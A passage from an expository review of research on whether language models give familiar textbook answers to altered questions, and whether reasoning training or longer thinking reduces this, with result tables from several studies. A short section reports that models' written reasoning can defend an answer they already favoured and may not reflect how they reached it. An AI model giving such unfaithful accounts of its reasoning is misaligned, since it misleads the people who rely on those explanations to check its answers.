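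The same team's 2025 experiments with random tokens led to a formula for the error rate. Zhang and colleagues used it to predict the errors of models fine-tuned on ordinary language, and the predictions were close, off by an average of 8% of the actual rate. But the fine-tuned models still had to memorise answers that followed from no rule. For example, they had to learn one invented name as the answer to who is a renowned physicist and a different one as the answer to who is not. If a model gave the first name both times, the error rate can't show whether the first name overrode the second or the model never learned the second.

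A better experiment would use an invented rule that a model can apply to new cases. Suppose that in a fictional country, the sale of a boat is void unless the harbour master stamps the contract, but sales between siblings need no stamp. The standard case is an unstamped sale between strangers. Researchers would train three copies of an open model on 10, 100 or 1,000 differently worded examples of this case. Each copy's training data would also include the same 100 passages explaining the exception for siblings, and enough unrelated text to make the three datasets equal in length. The altered question would describe an unstamped sale to the seller's sister.

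| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Override increases from 10 to 1,000 examples, even in copies that can state the exception |
| A supposed slip | Override nearly disappears when the prompt confirms that the buyer really is the seller's sister |
| A missed detail | The model overlooks "sister" just as often under a rule with no standard case |
| Missing knowledge | The model can't say whether siblings need a stamp |
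| Later training | The examples cause override when added after pretraining, but not when mixed into it |
| A striking cue | A vivid but irrelevant detail changes the answer about equally often in all three copies |
| A flawed question | People who have just read the rule disagree with the official answer |

Some of these results could occur together. For example, if a familiar case makes a change look more like a mistake, override would increase with the number of examples, and the confirmation would still remove it. Researchers would therefore need to run the checks on all three copies and repeat the training with several invented rules, in case the boats or siblings themselves affect the answers. They would also need a paired design, because 10 examples may be too few to teach a copy the standard case.

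## What reasoning training changes

Models may favour familiar answers because they are trained to predict the next word. If so, later reasoning training might weaken that tendency, since it rewards correct answers, however unlikely they are as text. It has clearly helped with some tasks, but there is also evidence that long reasoning can lead a model back to solving the familiar problem instead of the altered one.

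### How it could help

Suppose a developer includes Rosa's question in reasoning training, and the model tries it many times. The answer "unenforceable" gets no reward, however many web pages contain it. The answer "enforceable" is rewarded, and training makes the steps that led to it more likely. A model with an 80% chance of giving the wrong answer still gets it right in one attempt out of five, so it has plenty of successes to learn from. A model with a 98% chance of being wrong succeeds only about once in 50 attempts and learns more slowly.

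Reasoning training can discourage the familiar answer only if the training questions include cases where that answer is wrong. If 40 out of every 41 questions about oral land sales are the textbook case, a model that always answers "unenforceable" gets about 98% of the reward. Frequency would then matter much as it does in pretraining, although developers choose these questions and could add as many altered ones as they like.

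Writing out the steps could also give the changed fact more weight. Take the model that had learned a strength of only 10 to 1 for the letter, which left it with an 80% chance of the wrong answer. Now suppose it first writes "Rosa's letter is a sufficient memorandum". The model may know what follows from that sentence much better than it knows what follows from a letter, because texts about guarantees and leases use the same wording. If the sentence has a learned strength of 1,000 to 1, the prior odds of 40 to 1 become 1 to 25 and the chance of the wrong answer falls to 4%. (The letter adds nothing more, because the sentence already takes it into account.)

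The result then depends on whether the model writes that sentence or instead writes "contracts for the sale of land must be in writing", which leaves the odds at 40 to 1. If it writes the useful sentence 70% of the time and the unhelpful one otherwise, its overall chance of a wrong answer is about 32%. If it writes the useful one only 10% of the time, the chance is about 88%, which is higher than if it had answered immediately.

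Some evidence suggests that writing out the steps itself matters. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4 to decode words whose letters had been shifted along the alphabet, working one letter at a time. It scored zero on most shifts without written steps and averaged 32% with them. The benefit largely disappeared when the researchers told it to write an asterisk in place of each letter, even if they also told it to think of the correct letter silently.

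### Written steps are predicted text too

The same experiment shows how the pull toward likely answers could persist when a model reasons in steps. The model produces both its steps and its final answer by predicting tokens, so it can still give a likely answer after the steps have led to an unlikely one. For example, if the steps give the letters S, T, A and Z, the model may answer "STAY" instead of "STAZ".

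Prabhakar and colleagues used seven-letter strings, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most likely strings and 26% of the least likely. It scored almost perfectly on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so the reasoning wasn't beyond it. The researchers also compared the letters in its steps with its final answers, for 100 strings of each kind:

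| Shift and type of string | All letters right in the steps | Of these, wrong final answer | Some letters wrong in the steps | Of these, right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, likely | 26 | 7 | 74 | 34 |
| 4, unlikely | 21 | 14 | 79 | 1 |
| 13, likely | 16 | 1 | 84 | 55 |
| 13, unlikely | 16 | 9 | 84 | 19 |

With a shift of 4, GPT-4 worked out 21 of the unlikely strings correctly in its steps, then gave a different final answer for 14 of them. When the right answer was a common word, the same tendency to depart from its steps often led it to the right answer despite mistakes in them. By analogy, a model could write that Rosa's letter satisfies the statute of frauds and still conclude that the agreement is unenforceable. The numbers are small, and GPT-4 wrote out steps because it was prompted to, not because of reasoning training.

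A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, does the same thing. In an example from *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025), it correctly decodes the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then answers "infield" instead of "infidel". Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt helped considerably on some tasks. Fine-tuning parts of the model on correct answers helped more consistently, even though none of the answer tokens in the test had appeared in the fine-tuning examples. Afterwards, the model's errors no longer depended on how common the right answer was. Training on correct answers can therefore remove the influence of answer frequency, at least within a narrow task such as counting letters or forming acronyms.

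### Steps that defend an answer

Reasoning steps can also justify an answer that the model was already likely to give. In the land example, the model would start from "unenforceable" and produce a reason why the letter doesn't count, perhaps that Rosa sent it a day late.

In *MedEinst*, GPT-5 explained away the changed finding in 22% of its errors. That figure is based on what the model wrote, which may not reflect how it reached its diagnosis.

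*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) audits whether models' written medical reasoning is linked to the answers that follow it. It found no evidence of a link beyond chance in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, although the paper's main measure wasn't available for these three models. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edits used in the audit and didn't agree on any that clearly changed the correct answer. The audit is therefore evidence about whether the reasoning steps matter, not about whether models give the textbook answer to altered questions.

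### The first test of a reasoning model

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (October 2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their experiments from *Embers of Autoregression* on a model with reasoning training, the September 2024 preview of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning but reported how many tokens it used, so the researchers could measure difficulty by token count as well as accuracy.

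Output probability still affected o1's performance in all four tasks tested: decoding ciphers, translating from Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing lists of words. In the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, compared with 13% to 51% for GPT-4 in 2023. Although o1 was far more accurate, the gap between likely and unlikely messages was no smaller. It also tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was unlikely.

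Task frequency affected o1 much less than earlier models. Those models had been much worse at rare tasks, such as joining the second letters of words instead of the first, while o1 did about equally well on both. But o1 was so accurate that an effect could have been hidden, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When o1 had to sort words that all began with "i", which meant comparing later letters, it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When it decoded messages whose letters had been shifted by 13 or 12 places, it did about equally well on both shifts if the messages were likely, but better on the more common shift of 13 if they were unlikely.

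On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. The same was true of ciphers with the rarer shift. In the other three pairs of tasks, it used about the same number of tokens for both versions. A model might likewise answer both versions of a professional question correctly but need more reasoning for the altered one. If so, limiting its reasoning could make it give the textbook answer to the altered question again.

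McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible sources of the effect that remains in o1. The process of generating text may still favour likely strings, as it did for GPT-4. If o1 in effect chooses between several lines of reasoning, it may also select one that ends in a likely answer because that answer looks more plausible. They couldn't test either idea because o1's reasoning was hidden. They also couldn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, since o1 and GPT-4 may differ in many other ways.

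These results concern how sensitive models are to probability, not whether they override a fact stated in the question. They are good evidence that reasoning training can greatly improve performance on rare tasks, and that it did not eliminate a preference for likely answers in at least one early model.

### Restoring the familiar problem

In a well-known puzzle, each pair of rabbits produces a new pair every month once it matures, so the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...). Jang and colleagues changed the puzzle so that the rabbits are "permanently infertile" and their number never changes. A model without long reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as trivial, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile, and used the Fibonacci sequence.

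This is answer override in a model that had detected the changed fact. The researchers tested how common such errors are with 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered competition mathematics problems, 34 of them from the AIME, an American competition for school students. The models date from early 2025 or before. The table gives their accuracy on the altered versions:

| Model | Puzzles, short reasoning | Puzzles, long reasoning | AIME problems, short reasoning | AIME problems, long reasoning |
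|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% | 43% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% | 43% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% | 51% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% | 52% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 51% | 46% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30% | 38% | 46% | 42% |

Long reasoning lowered accuracy in most of these comparisons, sometimes by a lot. The columns compare short and long reasoning because even the models without reasoning training wrote out some steps, as every prompt told them to.

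Each of the first four rows compares the same model with its thinking mode off and on. The model had already received its reasoning training in both cases, so these rows show the effect of longer thinking, not of the training behind it. The last two rows are closer to a test of reasoning training, because DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are separately trained reasoning models. The differences in those rows are smaller, and QwQ-32B did better on the puzzles than the model it is compared with.

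Jang and colleagues also tested several models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with further reinforcement learning. The original solved 51% of the altered AIME problems, and four of the retrained versions solved between 33% and 44%. But a 32-billion-parameter model trained in a similar way solved 49%, compared with 46% for its starting model. There were only 34 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

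### Why longer reasoning might make things worse

Stopping Qwen3-32B early had opposite effects on the altered and original AIME problems. The researchers cut off its reasoning after a set number of tokens and made it answer:

| Limit on reasoning | Accuracy, altered problems | Accuracy, original problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51% | 29% |
| 6,000 tokens | 40% | 50% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36% | 57% |
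| No limit set | 30% | 73% |

The original problems are hard, so the model needed the extra reasoning. Many of the altered ones are much easier, and on some of them the model seems to have had the right answer early and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of the models' reasoning with written solutions to the original and altered problems. Using a program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, they calculated the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution than to the altered one. Accuracy changed little until this share reached about 40%, then fell sharply. When the final answer was wrong, later parts of the reasoning resembled the original solution more than early parts did.

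This is expected if the steps are predicted text. Once a model has written "temporarily infertile", both the familiar puzzle and the sentence it just wrote cue the next step, and the changed fact is further back. The land example has the same structure, since each step that discusses the writing requirement but doesn't mention the letter makes another such step more likely.

But more reasoning doesn't always hurt performance. When OpenAI's o4-mini was switched from its low to its high setting, it improved from 19% to 23% on the altered AIME problems and from 27% to 39% on problems adapted from another mathematics test. Reasoning training may also have taught these models to treat every competition problem as difficult, which could make a model search for a complicated reading of a simple problem even if the original wasn't in its training data.

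Some of the official answers are wrong as well, which matters because a model that reasons more carefully would lose marks. One altered problem asks for all real solutions of

(x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2

The official answers are 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so 3 is the only solution. Another problem asks for the least possible value of a + b when b can be any number above 1, but there is no least value. The puzzles are less prone to such errors and produce the largest drops, but all 80 are variations on ten ideas.

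*The Riddle Riddle* can't show whether thinking helps, because Fascendini and colleagues didn't compare the same models with thinking on and off. More thinking helped most of the models with TrapQA's scientist questions, but those questions have no original solution for a model to return to. Extra steps there give a model the chance to recall the fact that rules out the wrong name.

### Medical questions without the expected option

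A test on professional questions gave a more favourable result for reasoning models. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a common medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. In one question, the replaced option was "Reassurance", so the model had to reject every remaining treatment or test.

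The researchers tested six models in March and April 2025, asking all of them to reason step by step:

| Model | Right on the originals | Right after the change | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 58 to 63 of 68 | 33 to 42 of 68 | 26.5 to 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38.2 |

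The table gives a range for three of the models because the article's text and its own table disagree about which model had which drop. The three drops were 18, 23 and 25 questions. The article's figures for the other three models are consistent.

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models, lost the least accuracy on the altered questions. Something about their training probably helped, most likely the reasoning training. Their accuracy on the original questions doesn't explain the smaller drop, because one of the other models also got 63 originals right and then lost 23 on the altered versions. Writing out steps doesn't explain it either, since every model did that.

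However, 68 questions is a small sample, and only three questions separate DeepSeek-R1 from o3-mini after the change. The printed confidence intervals don't help much, because their limits correspond to a test of 74 questions instead of 68. (The lower limit for DeepSeek-R1, 2.70%, is 2 out of 74.)

The format is a bigger problem, because the errors aren't answer override as defined here. The patient's details stayed the same, and the familiar answer was no longer among the options, so a model couldn't repeat it. A model that picked a wrong treatment may have avoided "None of the other answers" because that option is rarely correct in exams, or because it had learned to choose whatever looks most like a medical answer. Rejecting all the other options is also harder than recognising the best one. No doctors took the test, so nobody knows how much their scores would have dropped.

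Bedi and colleagues see the drops as a sign of pattern matching. Frequency could cause such pattern matching, but they didn't measure how often the questions, the missing answers or the "none" option appear in training text. The result therefore shows that two reasoning models did better on an unfamiliar format, but it doesn't show that reasoning training overcame the effect of how often a particular case appears in that text.

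*MedEinst*, which does measure override, shows no such advantage. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had override rates near the middle of the range. Chen and colleagues conclude that written reasoning fails when a specific finding has to outweigh a strong prior. But they didn't test any model with and without reasoning, so the training may still have helped DeepSeek-R1.

On the mARC-QA questions, which offer a fairer comparison, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 2 percentage points higher than DeepSeek V3. This suggests that reasoning training made little difference there. The results may differ because writing enough steps lets a model check a list of options one by one, but doesn't help it judge how much weight to give a single finding. That is only a guess, and all of these models are now old.

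### Newer medical questions

Models from late 2025 do well on new medical questions. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, write 50 difficult exam questions each. The same six models checked the questions and then answered all 300, scoring between 86% and 92%. A search of more than 200,000 items from public medical question sets and similar sources found no exact or near-duplicate matches for the questions.

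Five physicians also answered a sample of 90 questions, with a combined accuracy of 86%. At least half of the models were right on 94% of the same questions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The models therefore didn't need to have seen the exact questions. But a newly worded question can still describe a typical case, in which the usual symptoms lead to the usual diagnosis. The test's design may even favour such cases, because a question stayed in the test only if at least four of the six models judged it valid and medically accurate. Prem and colleagues found that four of the models gave their highest accuracy rating more often to questions they had answered correctly, so an altered question that misled most of the models might have been excluded.

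### The best models in late 2026

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 simple questions, more than half of which include an image. The questions come in groups of four, and those in each group require the same skill. Some are altered versions of famous riddles, and none are professional questions.

On a single try, the five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time. The stricter measure requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a group, or 16 in all. The researchers collected six answers per question. If c of them are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is

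C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things out of n. A model that is right five times out of six therefore scores only 5/15, or 33%, on that question. Multiplying the scores of the four questions gives the score for the group.

By this measure, the five best models averaged 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74%. If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual score is much higher, which means errors cluster on particular questions. Across the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

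A single correct answer to an altered question is weak evidence that a model can handle that kind of alteration, because the model may fail on a closely related question or on the same question the next time.

In 8% of the wrong answers, and less than 1% of all answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of using the changed detail. These figures don't measure how often a familiar answer overrides a changed detail, because most of the questions have no famous version. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, so familiar versions and false premises could account for as much as 30% of the rest. Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, sorted the errors into types, and people only spot-checked its labels.

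The questions are also harder for models than a random selection, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model in a test panel had failed. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team finished collecting questions.

Most of the models had a lower and a higher thinking setting, and more thinking generally made them more consistent. On the stricter measure, GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 74% to 92% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 35% to 68%, while Gemini 4 Neon stayed at about 86%. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8% with no thinking, 37% at its low setting and 45% at its high one.

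The average gain was only 2 percentage points for counting objects in images, but 29 points for questions whose strict instructions require a model to suppress the answer it would naturally give. Those questions resemble altered ones in that respect, although the natural answer needn't be famous. Unlike the early-2025 models that went back to Fibonacci's rabbits, these models mostly used the extra reasoning to follow the instructions they were given.
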